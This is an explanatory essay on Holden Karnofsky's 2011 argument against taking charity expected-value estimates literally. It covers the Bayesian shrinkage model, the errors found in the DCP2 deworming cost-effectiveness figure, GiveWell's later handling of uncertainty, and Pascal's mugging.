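# Karnofsky's "Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry" and the argument against taking expected value estimates literally

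## What the 2011 posts argue and how the model works

GiveWell evaluates charities and recommends a small number of them to donors. In 2011 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote two blog posts on how far donors should trust calculations of the good their money will do. In August, in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, he argued that donors should adjust a rough estimate towards what they already had reason to believe. In November, in *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, he used the same mathematics to argue that where information is poor, donors do more good by checking a charity from many angles than by working on the calculation.

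The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Value can be any measure of good, such as lives saved. A donation with a 1% chance of saving 500 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of five lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility as the same kind of average, taken over the utilities of an act's possible outcomes.

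Karnofsky accepted the use of expected value but objected to one way of estimating it, which he called explicit expected value, or EEV. Someone using EEV writes down a formula, fills it with guesses, and ranks the options by the result without adjusting for how reliable the calculation is. People who reason this way often admit that their figure is rough, but they say it is unbiased, as likely to be too low as too high, and conclude that they can use it as the expected value.

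Karnofsky had particular opponents in mind. Giving What We Can, a society of donors that the philosopher Toby Ord helped launch in 2009, had used a published cost figure to argue for a deworming charity. A website called the Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy rated lobbying for more foreign aid at 8 to 22 times the value of giving to VillageReach, a health charity that GiveWell recommended. GiveWell also kept meeting donors who held that charities working against human extinction must come first, because the stakes were so high that any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

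Some of his objections to EEV don't rely on mathematics. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. EEV favours the research. If most donors gave this way, charities would do best by announcing a programme with a high theoretical value and disclosing nothing about how they ran it. Karnofsky also thought that EEV too often leaves no justification for costly sceptical inquiry into whatever currently ranks first. That seems too strong, because discovering that the leading option is worthless would redirect a lot of money, and an expected value calculation can count that benefit if it includes a realistic chance of being badly wrong.

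### Pulling an estimate back towards the prior

Karnofsky's clearest example is a choice between two restaurants. The new one has 3 reviews on Yelp, averaging 5 stars, and the older one has 200, averaging 4.75. Ranking by the average favours the new restaurant, which seems plainly wrong. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with the same problem by treating every beer as if it started with ten reviews at the site's overall average, which was then 3.66. With the same adjustment, the new restaurant scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or about 3.97, and the old one about 4.70.

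The ten imaginary reviews serve as a prior, meaning the probabilities one gives to an option's possible values before seeing the estimate. BeerAdvocate offered no reason for choosing ten rather than one or a hundred. Karnofsky recalled that the site had once used a higher number, and that lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones when the site lowered it. Choosing a prior is harder for charities, because nobody knows the average good done per dollar, or even whether to use the average for deworming charities, health charities, or all altruistic spending.

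A charity estimate also has no count of reviews to show how much weight it deserves. Karnofsky instead used the estimate error, which is the spread of likely differences between an estimate and the true value. He assumed that the prior and the error both follow normal distributions, or bell curves, with the standard deviation measuring their width. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request. Under Bayes's rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, the donor should make a Bayesian adjustment by averaging the prior and the estimate, weighting each by its precision (one divided by the square of its standard deviation).

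Choose units in which the average charity scores 0, and a charity one standard deviation better, which puts it in the top 16%, scores 1. The prior then has mean 0 and precision 1. An estimate of X with error s has precision 1/s², so the weighted average is

(1 × 0 + (1/s²) × X) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (1 + s²).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 0.1 becomes about 9.9, so the donor can take the estimate almost literally. With an error of 1, as wide as the prior, it becomes 5. With an error of 10, it becomes about 0.1 and barely changes the donor's initial view.

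Even an unbiased estimate needs correcting. "Unbiased" means that for any given charity the errors cancel out on average, but a donor knows the estimate and has to infer the true value. Among charities that score 2 on an estimate with an error of 1, many are fairly ordinary ones that were overestimated by chance, because ordinary charities are so much more common. The group's true values average 1. In a comment on GiveWell's August post, Ord compared this to an IQ score of 150 on one test. Since the population averages 100, the best guess for a second test is below 150.

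On the discussion forum LessWrong, where GiveWell's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* also appeared, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the worked examples. He argued that if the prior is right, an estimate so far outside it should almost never turn up, and a donor who sees one should suspect the inputs instead of averaging them. The arithmetic supports him for the two more precise cases. An estimate of 10 lies about seven standard deviations from what one would expect from the prior and the error when the error is 1, but only one when the error is 10. His objection therefore barely applies to the rough estimates, which were Karnofsky's real concern.

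Another LessWrong commenter, Cunningham, raised a different worry. People who estimate a charity's value have usually drawn on a prior of their own, so a reader should correct their figure only as far as the two priors differ. Say an evaluator's raw data give 10 with an error of 1, and she adjusts this to 5 before publishing. A reader who takes the 5 as raw and applies the formula again gets 2.5, and has counted the prior twice. This can easily happen. GiveWell's much later *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes sceptical adjustments to the treatment effects in GiveWell's model of vitamin A supplements. Anyone who then shrank the model's final estimate by the full formula would repeat part of that correction. Karnofsky said in 2011 that he had never seen a formal adjustment of this kind in the published estimates he had examined, but the choice of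 inputs could still include an informal one, and applying the formula would not reveal it.

### One rough estimate

The November post is about back-of-the-envelope calculations, for which Karnofsky set the error, s, equal to the estimate, X. He had done the same in August in his response to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger makes enormous threats. He called the calculated value the initial estimate, and the value a donor should expect after the adjustment the final estimate. With s = X, the formula gives a final estimate of X/(X² + 1).

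This curve peaks at 0.5 when X = 1 and then falls. An initial estimate of 2 gives 0.4, 10 gives about 0.1, and 1,000 gives 0.001. On these assumptions, no single rough calculation, however high its result, can justify believing that a charity is more than half a standard deviation better than average.

Karnofsky makes this assumption to hold fixed the chance that the calculation is worthless. Whatever X is, the error leaves a 16% chance that the true value is average or below. An estimate of 1 has a likely range of 0 to 2, and an estimate of 1,000 has a likely range of 0 to 2,000. The second range is so wide that the error curve is almost flat where the prior is concentrated, so an estimate of 1,000 gives the donor hardly any reason to move away from the prior.

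Karnofsky had complained in August about donors who multiply an optimistic figure by 10% or 1% to be on the safe side. Under the November formula, the correct multiplier is about 1% for an initial estimate of 10, but about one in a million for an estimate of 1,000. A donor who applies 1% to the larger estimate ends up with a figure ten thousand times too high.

All of this depends on the error growing in step with the estimate, and several readers doubted that it does. Ord agreed that larger estimates should carry larger errors, but not that the errors should grow "quite so much", and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. An error of X/2 makes little difference, since the final estimate still peaks, though at X = 2 and with a value of 1. Karnofsky had published a spreadsheet for this case alongside the post. An error of √X matters more, because the final estimate is then X/(X + 1), which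 rises towards 1 and never turns down. If the error grows more slowly than √X, the final estimate has no ceiling. The claim that a higher estimate can be worse news therefore needs an error that grows faster than √X.

Ron Noble, another commenter on GiveWell's November post, called the assumption "extremely unrealistic" for a different reason. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the more strongly a calculation suggests that a charity is the best ever, the higher the probability one must also give to its being the worst ever. Noble saw no basis for that.

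Karnofsky conceded that strict proportion cannot be exactly right, since it makes very low estimates absurdly precise. But he replied that if a rough calculation comes out at 500 standard deviations instead of 5, the chance that the right answer is zero does not change in any obvious way, so treating it as constant is a fair simplification. He also said the curve matched his own reactions. If his calculation for bed nets had come out at $0.0001 per life saved, he would have assumed he had made a mistake.

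This is a better reply to Ord than to Noble. A roughly constant chance of worthlessness is believable for back-of-the-envelope work. A constant chance of harm as large as the hoped-for benefit is a separate assumption, which comes only from choosing a bell curve. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* gave an example that a bell curve fits badly, in which someone announces a safe HIV vaccine at $20 a dose. Most likely, either the claim is false and a donation achieves nothing, or it is true and the charity is extremely effective. A mediocre vaccine at $4,000 a dose is much less likely than either. Another reader there asked why suspicion of high estimates should count twice, once in the prior and again in the error. Karnofsky's footnote to the post gives a partial answer. People use quite different methods to estimate different charities, so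 the size of an estimate can be a clue to how far off it might be.

Karnofsky said that anyone who finds a normal distribution implausible for charities can run the same analysis on the logarithm of the good done. The algebra still works, but the assumption about error changes. A chain of multiplied guesses might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, whatever its size. In logarithms that is a constant error, and with a constant error the final estimate keeps rising with the initial one. The downturn, where higher initial estimates lead to lower final ones, returns only if uncertainty grows with the estimate. An estimate three orders of magnitude above average has to be uncertain by about three orders of magnitude, and an estimate six above by about six. Guy Srinivasan, who found a slip in Amodei's log-normal version (the error there has a median of 1, not a mean of 1), reran the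 numbers and reported that large final estimates were still very hard to reach when the error was high enough. That supports discounting rough estimates heavily, which is a weaker claim than the downturn.

### Several estimates, and shared mistakes

Suppose K estimates of the same charity all come out at X, each with an independent error of X. Averaging them divides the error by √K. The final estimate becomes X/(1 + X²/K), or KX/(X² + K), which peaks at √K/2 when X = √K.

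| Independent estimates (K) | Final estimate if X = 1 | Final estimate if X = 10 | Highest final estimate for any X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 (at X = 1) |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 (at X = 2) |
| 25 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.5 (at X = 5) |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 (at X = 10) |

With one estimate each, a charity rated 1 ranks above a charity rated 10. The two rank equally with ten estimates each, and with more than ten, the charity rated 10 ranks higher. Karnofsky concluded that donors should focus on quantifying their options when information is good and on getting better information when it is poor.

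Karnofsky noted that different cost-effectiveness calculations for one charity tend to use the same background data and make the same simplifications, so their errors tend to be correlated. Additional calculations therefore add less information than independent estimates would. He did not formalize this, but it is easy to add to the model. If every pair of errors has correlation r, averaging K estimates gives an error variance of X² × (1 + (K − 1)r)/K, so the K estimates are equivalent to only K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent ones. This number approaches 1/r as K grows, so the peak of the final estimate can never pass 1/(2√r). With r = 0.25, even unlimited calculations are equivalent to only four independent ones, and the peak stays below 1. Ten calculations are already equivalent to about three. The charity rated 10 would then never get a higher final estimate than the charity rated 1, because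 that would require the equivalent of more than ten independent estimates.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that dependent sources carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

This is why the November title refers to "critical inquiry", which means testing a charity's claims from many angles and looking for places where they could be false. Karnofsky compared the work to investigative journalism and early-stage research. Each time a claim that could have failed survives a check, the case for the charity becomes more robust, meaning that it holds up under independent examination, and the estimate error shrinks as if K had gone up. The comparison to raising K is loose, because confirming that a charity's bed nets reached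 the villages rules out one way the first estimate could be worthless but does not produce a second estimate of good per dollar. Karnofsky acknowledged that such a finding reduces the error by less than an ideal independent estimate would. The curves also describe only the case in which every check agrees with the first figure, although an investigation is worth doing partly because a check may disagree.

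The model also fits a rule that GiveWell had adopted years before. Its staff had come to think that most cost-effectiveness estimates for charities were extraordinarily rough, so they preferred charities whose estimated cost-effectiveness was above a certain bar, but did not use the estimates to rank charities above it. Jonah Sinick, a commenter, put the bar for international health charities at the time at about $1,000 per life saved. Under this rule, a charity whose initial estimated cost-effectiveness is too low is a poor choice however good its evidence. A charity with an estimate far above the bar gets no extra credit under the rule, whereas the model's curve, read strictly, implies that GiveWell should mark it down.

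### The goal and the method

The title of the August post led several readers to think that Karnofsky was rejecting expected value as a guide to action. In his comment, Ord separated the question of whether to choose the option with the highest expected value from the question of how to calculate it. He thought that choosing the highest was not very controversial in this kind of decision, and he agreed that the calculation should not rely on unadjusted figures. He added that Giving What We Can had been informally weighting its estimates towards a prior since before its launch.

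Karnofsky told readers in 2011 that he aimed to maximize the expected good of his giving and was neutral about risk. In GiveWell's *Deep value judgments and worldview characteristics* (2013), he described the organisation as working broadly within an expected value framework, and not trying to "maximize the chance that we do some good". So the preference for strong evidence in the 2011 posts reflects a view about which donations do the most good on average, rather than a wish to avoid risk.

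Amodei thought Ord's distinction was correct but made the disagreement look smaller than it was. He read Karnofsky as making a practical but very general objection, that explicit calculations are usually too hard to do well and that rougher tools such as heuristics and intuition often come closer to the true expected value. He compared the explicit method to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on earth, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice. He argued that how a donor approximates expected value can affect the final choice as much as whether the donor is averse to risk.

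Karnofsky wanted to make the adjustment by intuition too. The formula requires a donor to put numbers on both the prior and the error, which he doubted anyone could do reasonably for most charities. He thought his intuition drew on far more information than he could list, though he admitted that trusting it can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe. Participants in the discussion cited psychological evidence on both sides. Sinick cited an experiment in which people who had to give reasons for their ratings of jams agreed less with expert tasters than people who simply rated them. Tobi Fankhänel cited research by Robyn Dawes in which crude linear formulas consistently beat experts' overall judgments. Karnofsky accepted that such formulas sometimes win, but thought this had little bearing on his argument, because an expected value calculation is often complicated and uses guesses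 as inputs. This is a fair defence of his case against EEV, but it gives less support to his confidence in unaided judgment, which is what Dawes was testing.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his position depended little on the mathematics. In August he wrote that he had more confidence in his intuitions than in the framework, and would probably still oppose EEV if the framework turned out to be flawed. In November he called the model an "illustration/explication" of his views and asked readers to attribute it to him alone and not to GiveWell. When Noble and others criticized its assumptions, he answered that all models simplify and that nobody had offered a better one with different broad conclusions. Because the model illustrates his views, it isn't evidence for them, and it gives people who don't share his intuitions little reason to agree with him. It does show what someone has to believe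 about priors and errors to reach his conclusion.

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher involved with Giving What We Can, stated the opposing view most directly. He wrote that, after a proper effort to gather evidence, the best expected value calculation one can make is "by far the most important input" into a large philanthropic decision. Sinick gave a reason for leaning that way, which was that charities may differ in value by many orders of magnitude and unaided intuition is often insensitive to differences of that size. Amodei compared Beckstead's statement with Karnofsky's preference for an openly stated intuition over a rough formula. He said that each was right in some cases and that the open question was which applied to charity.

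## Aid charities and the deworming estimate

Karnofsky's model grew out of a 2010 argument with Giving What We Can about deworming charities, which support mass treatment of schoolchildren for parasitic worms. Giving What We Can gave its top rating to two of them, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and Deworm the World. It relied heavily on an estimate that treating soil-transmitted worms cost $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a unit of health lost to illness or early death. The estimate came from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 report by the World Bank, the World Health Organization and others.

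GiveWell liked deworming but recommended neither charity. Its *Neglected tropical disease charities* (2010) reported that the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative would not share its budget. Deworm the World had published nothing on its spending and had not answered two emails.

Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can replied that donors could recommend Deworm the World anyway. It spent about 74% of its money on technical assistance and on expanding programmes in Kenya and India. Even if the other 26% achieved nothing, the cost would rise only from $3.4 to $4.6 per DALY, which was still slightly better than DCP2's most optimistic figure for the standard tuberculosis treatment.

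Karnofsky objected that advising a government is not the same as treating children, and that nobody knew how much the advice added. He also thought the $3.4 figure was too rough to use in this way. In the comments on GiveWell's *Cost-effectiveness estimates*, Crouch argued that if an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, its uncertainty should matter only to a donor who dislikes risk. Karnofsky answered with an example about height. Men average 69 inches, with a standard deviation of 3, and a very unreliable measurement puts Alan at 100 inches and Bob at 20. Both men are probably close to 69 inches, so Bob's full height is probably greater than half of Alan's, even though the measurements taken literally imply the opposite. Similarly, a charity that wastes nothing may do more good with a donation than one that wastes half its money, even if the second charity's programme has a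 much higher cost-effectiveness estimate.

The two sides also disagreed about how widely cost-effectiveness varies. Crouch thought it varied by a factor of 10,000 between health interventions but only by a factor of 10 between charities carrying out the same intervention, and concluded that choosing the right intervention mattered most. Karnofsky replied that a badly run charity can achieve nothing or do harm. He also guessed that error explained about as much of the variation among published estimates as real differences did. If so, by his rough calculation, a twofold advantage in how well a charity worked could outweigh a fivefold advantage in the estimate for its programme. The logarithmic version of his model gives a similar result, shrinking the fivefold advantage to √5, or about 2.2, which nearly equals the twofold advantage.

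### Five errors in a spreadsheet

GiveWell had reason to doubt the $3.41 figure because a well-known trial in Kenya by the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer implied a cost of $280 per DALY for the same kind of treatment. GiveWell's staff corresponded with six scholars over several months before obtaining the spreadsheet behind the DCP2 figure. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, published in September 2011, reported five errors, and the researchers who had produced the estimate confirmed the major ones.

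Nearly all the calculated benefit came from preventing one symptom, mental impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of this impairment as having it, which overstated the cases twentyfold. It also assigned the cases expected among a million children to a group of about 209,000, which overstated them another fivefold. The third error came from a published table of disability weights, where 0 means full health and 1 means death. Two entries were swapped, so the impairment was weighted at 0.463 instead of 0.024. The last two errors, both for whipworm, were another swap of weights and a wrong duration.

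| Version of the calculation | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| As DCP2 published it | $3.41 |
| With the first three errors corrected | $515 |
| With all five corrected | $326 |
| With lifelong effects also counted | $138 |
| Separate estimate by Jonah Sinick, then a GiveWell volunteer | $83 |

DCP2 also misprinted its estimate for schistosomiasis, a different worm disease, as $3.36–$6.92 per DALY instead of $336–$692. GiveWell thought the corrected DCP2 figures were too high, so its own best guess for deworming was $30–$80 per DALY.

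These mistakes are a strong argument for checking, but they are not the random errors of roughly known size that Karnofsky's model assumes. Nobody had allowed for a hundredfold error in a report of this standing, and Crouch said he would have called such calculation errors "very unlikely". Averaging in more estimates from the same spreadsheet would not have helped either. GiveWell found the problem because the results of an independent trial conflicted with the estimate, and because the inputs made no sense on inspection. They implied that roundworm caused 11.2 million DALYs a year among children aged 5 to 14 in Latin America, when the official figure was 31,000.

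Participants disagreed about how far to generalize. Beckstead thought there was a 90% chance that simple mistakes had not made another highly rated DCP2 figure wrong by a factor of 100, and a 70% chance that they had not made it wrong by a factor of 10. He considered that good enough to keep using the figures. A GiveWell analyst noted that 97% of all DCP2 estimates were within a factor of 100 of their average, and 69% were within a factor of 10. Beckstead's probabilities were therefore consistent with every intervention being equally good and the estimates differing only because of mistakes. The comparison shows how little confidence his probabilities expressed, though it doesn't show that the differences were mistakes.

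Crouch drew the opposite lesson from GiveWell and argued that the world needed more research on cost-effectiveness because simple improvements brought such large gains. Carl Shulman made a similar point in a comment on GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*. He argued that DCP2 had cost about $3.5 million, a tiny sum compared with the billions that donors spend on aid, and that a similar amount could pay independent teams to challenge the existing estimates. Karnofsky agreed that such teams would catch blunders, but he thought a harder problem would remain, because simple estimates ignore local conditions and detailed ones become too complicated for disease specialists to check.

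Giving What We Can accepted the correction, and in *Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2012) it replaced its original figure of about $5 per DALY with one of about $170, derived from GiveWell's work. It kept recommending both charities, partly because they handed their programmes over to governments, and it thought this might plausibly multiply the benefit by five. That multiplier was another rough guess, and it greatly affected the result.

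### Bed nets against deworming

In the comments on GiveWell's August post, a reader named David Barry urged Karnofsky to put numbers on his adjustments. Karnofsky replied by explaining why he preferred bed nets, which protect sleepers from malarial mosquitoes, to deworming. Deaths are concrete events that people tend to report, and the effect of nets often shows up in death rates. Deworming mostly reduces milder illness, which researchers have to model from questionable data. Several randomized trials and national campaigns had found similar results for nets, while a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of medical trials) had found mixed results for deworming. Karnofsky knew of only one randomized study of deworming that also tried to count benefits to untreated people, and it covered 75 schools in one part of Kenya.

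Sinick objected that researchers had studied national deworming programmes too, in Uganda, Cambodia and elsewhere. Karnofsky answered that the ones he knew of had measured only whether worm infections fell, which nobody doubted. It remained uncertain whether fewer worms made children healthier, and another study of infection rates would not settle that. He wanted checks from different angles, such as the trials, campaigns and death records for nets, each of which could have exposed a different weakness in the case.

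GiveWell ranked the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, first and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) second for the 2011 holiday season. It had refused to recommend SCI in 2010, when the published cost of deworming was $3.41 per DALY, but now recommended it even though its best guess of the cost was roughly ten to twenty times higher. Its staff had grown more optimistic about SCI after a visit to London. Learning more about the charity had evidently mattered more to GiveWell than the increase in the estimated cost.

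### How wide the prior is, and what shape

Barry had already done his own calculation to find out why GiveWell and Giving What We Can disagreed. He took $100 per life saved as the DCP2 estimate for schistosomiasis treatment and assumed that a charity with this figure was in the top 5%, which he treated as 1.65 standard deviations better than a typical charity on a logarithmic scale. If the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude, one standard deviation is a factor of ten, and the typical charity spends 10^(2 + 1.65), or about $4,500, per life saved. If they span only one order of magnitude, the standard deviation is a quarter as large on the logarithmic scale, and the typical charity spends 10^(2 + 0.41), or about $260. Spans of two and three orders give about $670 and $1,700.

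Barry attributed the widest prior to GiveWell and the narrowest to Giving What We Can. An unexamined charity fails GiveWell's bar of about $1,000 per life under the widest prior but passes under the narrowest. Four days later he noted that he had left out a key step, since Karnofsky's argument required adjusting the DCP2 estimate itself and he had taken the $100 as correct. If saving a life averts 30 DALYs, the conversion that Giving What We Can later used, $100 per life matches the misprinted schistosomiasis figure of $3.36 per DALY. The correct figure of $336 would give about $10,000 per life. Correcting the input changes the answer by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of 17 for switching between the widest and narrowest priors.

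In a comment on GiveWell's November post, Shulman objected to the shape of the prior. He pointed out that a normal distribution gives a charity only one chance in hundreds of billions of being more than seven standard deviations above the mean. A donor who held that prior could never believe that any charity was 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, because a hoax or a systematic error would always be more likely. Even in hindsight, the donor would have to deny the enormous good done by smallpox vaccination and by the Green Revolution, in which the agronomist Norman Borlaug and others developed high-yielding crops.

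Ord agreed, and thought that even a lognormal prior, in which the logarithm of the good done follows a bell curve, made such successes too rare. A lognormal prior also gives zero probability to a charity doing harm. Karnofsky conceded that nobody should literally hold a normal prior over lives saved, but called a lognormal one "quite defensible".

A lognormal prior answers Shulman's objection only if it is wide. With Barry's wide prior, about one charity in 2,000 is 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, which is rare but believable. With his narrow prior, the chance is about one in 10^20, and smallpox vaccination remains as implausible as before. So Karnofsky needs the wide prior, but it discounts high estimates less. If an estimate is 100 times better than typical and has a standard error of one order of magnitude, the narrow prior cuts it to about 1.3 times typical, while the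 wide prior cuts it only to 10 times.

Giving What We Can's *Estimating the effectiveness of DCP2* showed that the DCP2 figures roughly follow a lognormal curve, but we can't tell from them which width is right, because their spread combines real differences with mistakes. A commenter in a later forum discussion, *How much do you believe your results*, argued that adjustments like Karnofsky's require errors about as large as the true differences, and that errors are rarely that large if a few interventions are vastly better than the rest. That is right if errors are always modest, but the deworming spreadsheet showed that a few errors can be vast too.

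### The optimizer's curse

The highest estimate on a list is likely to be too high. Suppose ten charities are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 too high on average, because the charity ranked first is the one with the largest error in its favour. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. A donor who picks the top charity will be disappointed, but may still have made the best available choice if all the estimates are equally noisy. If some are noisier than others, ranking by estimate favours the noisier ones. The DCP2 figure for deworming fits this pattern, since it made treatment for soil-transmitted worms the second most cost-effective intervention in the report.

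Smith and Winkler's remedy was the same Bayesian adjustment that Karnofsky proposed. Chris Smith, who had been the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, doubted in 2019 that donors could use it. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he agreed that it may work well for an organisation with long records of its estimates and the results, but philanthropists seldom have such records. He called the usual substitutes "wrong-way reductions", the writer David Chapman's term for a neat solution that depends on something nobody has.

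Smith also thought Karnofsky's position was odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation, however poorly justified the prior is. If Karnofsky could rarely do it, perhaps his intuitions were not priors, and he was recommending ordinary critical thinking under a mathematical name. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it hardly weakens the advice. Smith himself suggested distrusting models outside the range where people have tested them and preferring options that look good under several models, which is close to what Karnofsky had recommended.

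### What GiveWell did next

GiveWell soon based its case for deworming on different evidence. In a post that GiveWell published in January 2013, Barry described finding further errors in its spreadsheets, including another from DCP2. He also realized that GiveWell was recommending deworming because treated children might earn more as adults. The evidence for this came mainly from long-term follow-ups of the Kenya trial. In 2015 other researchers published reanalyses of the original trial, and Cochrane updated its review. GiveWell kept its recommendations, as it explained in *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review*.

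It did so while expecting that deworming probably achieved little. GiveWell (2016) repeated that most of its staff thought the programmes "more likely than not to have very little or no impact", with some chance of a very large one. By around 2018, according to GiveWell's *Deworm the World* page, four of its top charities supported deworming. These were bets on expected value, whereas bed nets had ranked first in 2011 because of strong evidence.

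The follow-ups found that deworming in childhood raised adult income by about 10% a year. GiveWell multiplies that effect by 13% because nobody has replicated the result and it looks implausibly large next to the small effects on schooling and other intermediate outcomes. For vitamin A supplements, the multiplier is 74%. In Karnofsky's formula, with a prior centred on no effect, a multiplier of 13% corresponds to an error whose standard deviation is about 2.6 times the prior's, and 74% corresponds to one about 0.6 times the prior's.

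GiveWell arrived at the 13% through three methods rather than that formula, according to *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022) by SoGive, a separate charity evaluator. One method predicted the income effect from mechanisms such as weight gain, another combined a series of intuitive probabilities, and the last was an overall best guess. SoGive rejected the two more intuitive methods and built a more formal Bayesian version of the first. Even that version depended on large judgments, because SoGive first cut the measured gain from 10.9% to 3.66% on the assumption that higher wages for treated children might come from jobs that other people would otherwise have had.

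A single discount can also make it unclear which problems it accounts for. *Deworming and decay*, by the charity evaluator Happier Lives Institute, objected that GiveWell assumed the income gains would last, although the data suggested that they faded. GiveWell's staff told the institute that they had strong prior beliefs about the effects over time and had already applied a conservative discount. An outsider could not tell how much of the 13% was meant to cover fading, and the institute asked GiveWell to explain its assumptions publicly.

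In August 2022 GiveWell took all four deworming programmes off its list of top charities. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reported that their outcomes were too uncertain, but that they might still be eligible for GiveWell's money through a new portfolio. The 2011 model does not explain this change, because GiveWell made confidence a separate requirement for the new list. In the model, weak evidence counts against a charity only by lowering its expected value, and GiveWell had already applied a discount for that.

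By December 2023, when GiveWell set out its approach to uncertainty, critics were asking it to use more formal methods. Noah Haber, who had won a GiveWell contest for criticism of its work, proposed simulating the range of possible results and ranking programmes by a low point in it, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell declined because this would penalize uncertainty a second time, but agreed to publish 25th and 75th percentiles for its key inputs and, in some cases, for the final result. An illustrative model of bed nets in Uganda gave a best guess of 18 times the value of handing out cash, with a range from 7 to 27.

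GiveWell's practice therefore became more numerical than Karnofsky had expected in 2011, but only slightly more formal. Its staff express their scepticism as explicit multipliers, which outsiders can see and dispute, but they choose most of these by judgment and do not specify a prior distribution. They apply the multipliers to individual inputs because they find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a final cost-effectiveness figure is. The role of the estimates changed much more. In 2011 GiveWell expected them to play a relatively small part in choosing between top charities, and by 2023 it called them the most important consideration, but not the only one. It also acknowledged that it could not tell whether the deworming discount made its model more accurate, because nobody observes the true effect of deworming on income.

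## Pascal's mugging and promises of enormous value

Karnofsky's model gives its most striking results when someone promises or threatens something enormous. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. However unlikely the threat is, the number seems large enough to make paying the better bet. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Yudkowsky thought the wager easy to answer, because there are countless possible gods and their infinite rewards can cancel out. That answer doesn't apply to the mugger's threat, which is finite.

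The carets stand for repeated powers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of threes (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7,625,597,484,987 layers. The number in the threat, 3^^^^3, is far larger still. Yudkowsky remarked that multiplying it by a fraction written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1 would still give pretty much 3^^^^3.

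In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) retold the case as a dialogue, with a promise in place of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep such a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal's expected gain is nearly 100 days, so he hands over the wallet.

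Pascal resisted the offer of money by lowering his probability that the mugger would deliver as the promise grew, but he lost his wallet when he named a single probability for promises of every size. People often make the same mistake when they try to be cautious by allowing a 99.99% chance that a calculation is completely wrong. The remaining 0.01% chance still gives a claimed value of X an expected value of 0.0001X, so a mugger can offset the discount by multiplying his claim by 10,000.

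In GiveWell's August post, Karnofsky answered the mugger with his formula for rough estimates, which values a claim of X at X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X when X is large. The formula values a claim of 10,000 at about 0.0001, whereas the 99.99% discount values it at 1. A threat to harm one person therefore deserves more weight than a threat to harm 100, which deserves more than a threat to harm 3^^^3. Karnofsky told readers of GiveWell's November post that a threat to kill one animal would worry him far more than a threat to kill an astronomical number of people.

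### When a larger claim deserves less weight

A mugger is almost certainly either telling the truth or lying, so his claim isn't much like a measurement with a bell-shaped error. Suppose the claim has a prior probability p of being true, and is worth N if true and nothing if false. Suppose also that the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of L, so it is L times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the claim is true becomes pL/(pL + 1 − p). This is close to pL when pL is small, so the claim's expected value is about pLN.

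The mugger can raise N as much as he likes, and as long as he only talks, L stays about the same. A larger claim then has less expected value only if p falls faster than 1/N. For a claim a hundred times larger, the expected value falls to a tenth if p is proportional to N^−1.5, but rises tenfold if p is proportional to N^−0.5.

Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, gave a small worked example. A charity hopes to invent "metawidgets", which have a prior probability of 49.99% of achieving nothing, 50% of a return of 1, and 0.01% of a return of 100. An analysis reports a return of 100. The analysis is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random, so this report is four times as likely if the true return is 100 as it is if the true return is 0 or 1. Even so, after updating on the report, the return of 100 contributes only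 8% as much to the expected value as the return of 1. If the extreme return were 10,000 with the same prior probability, it would contribute eight times as much as the return of 1.

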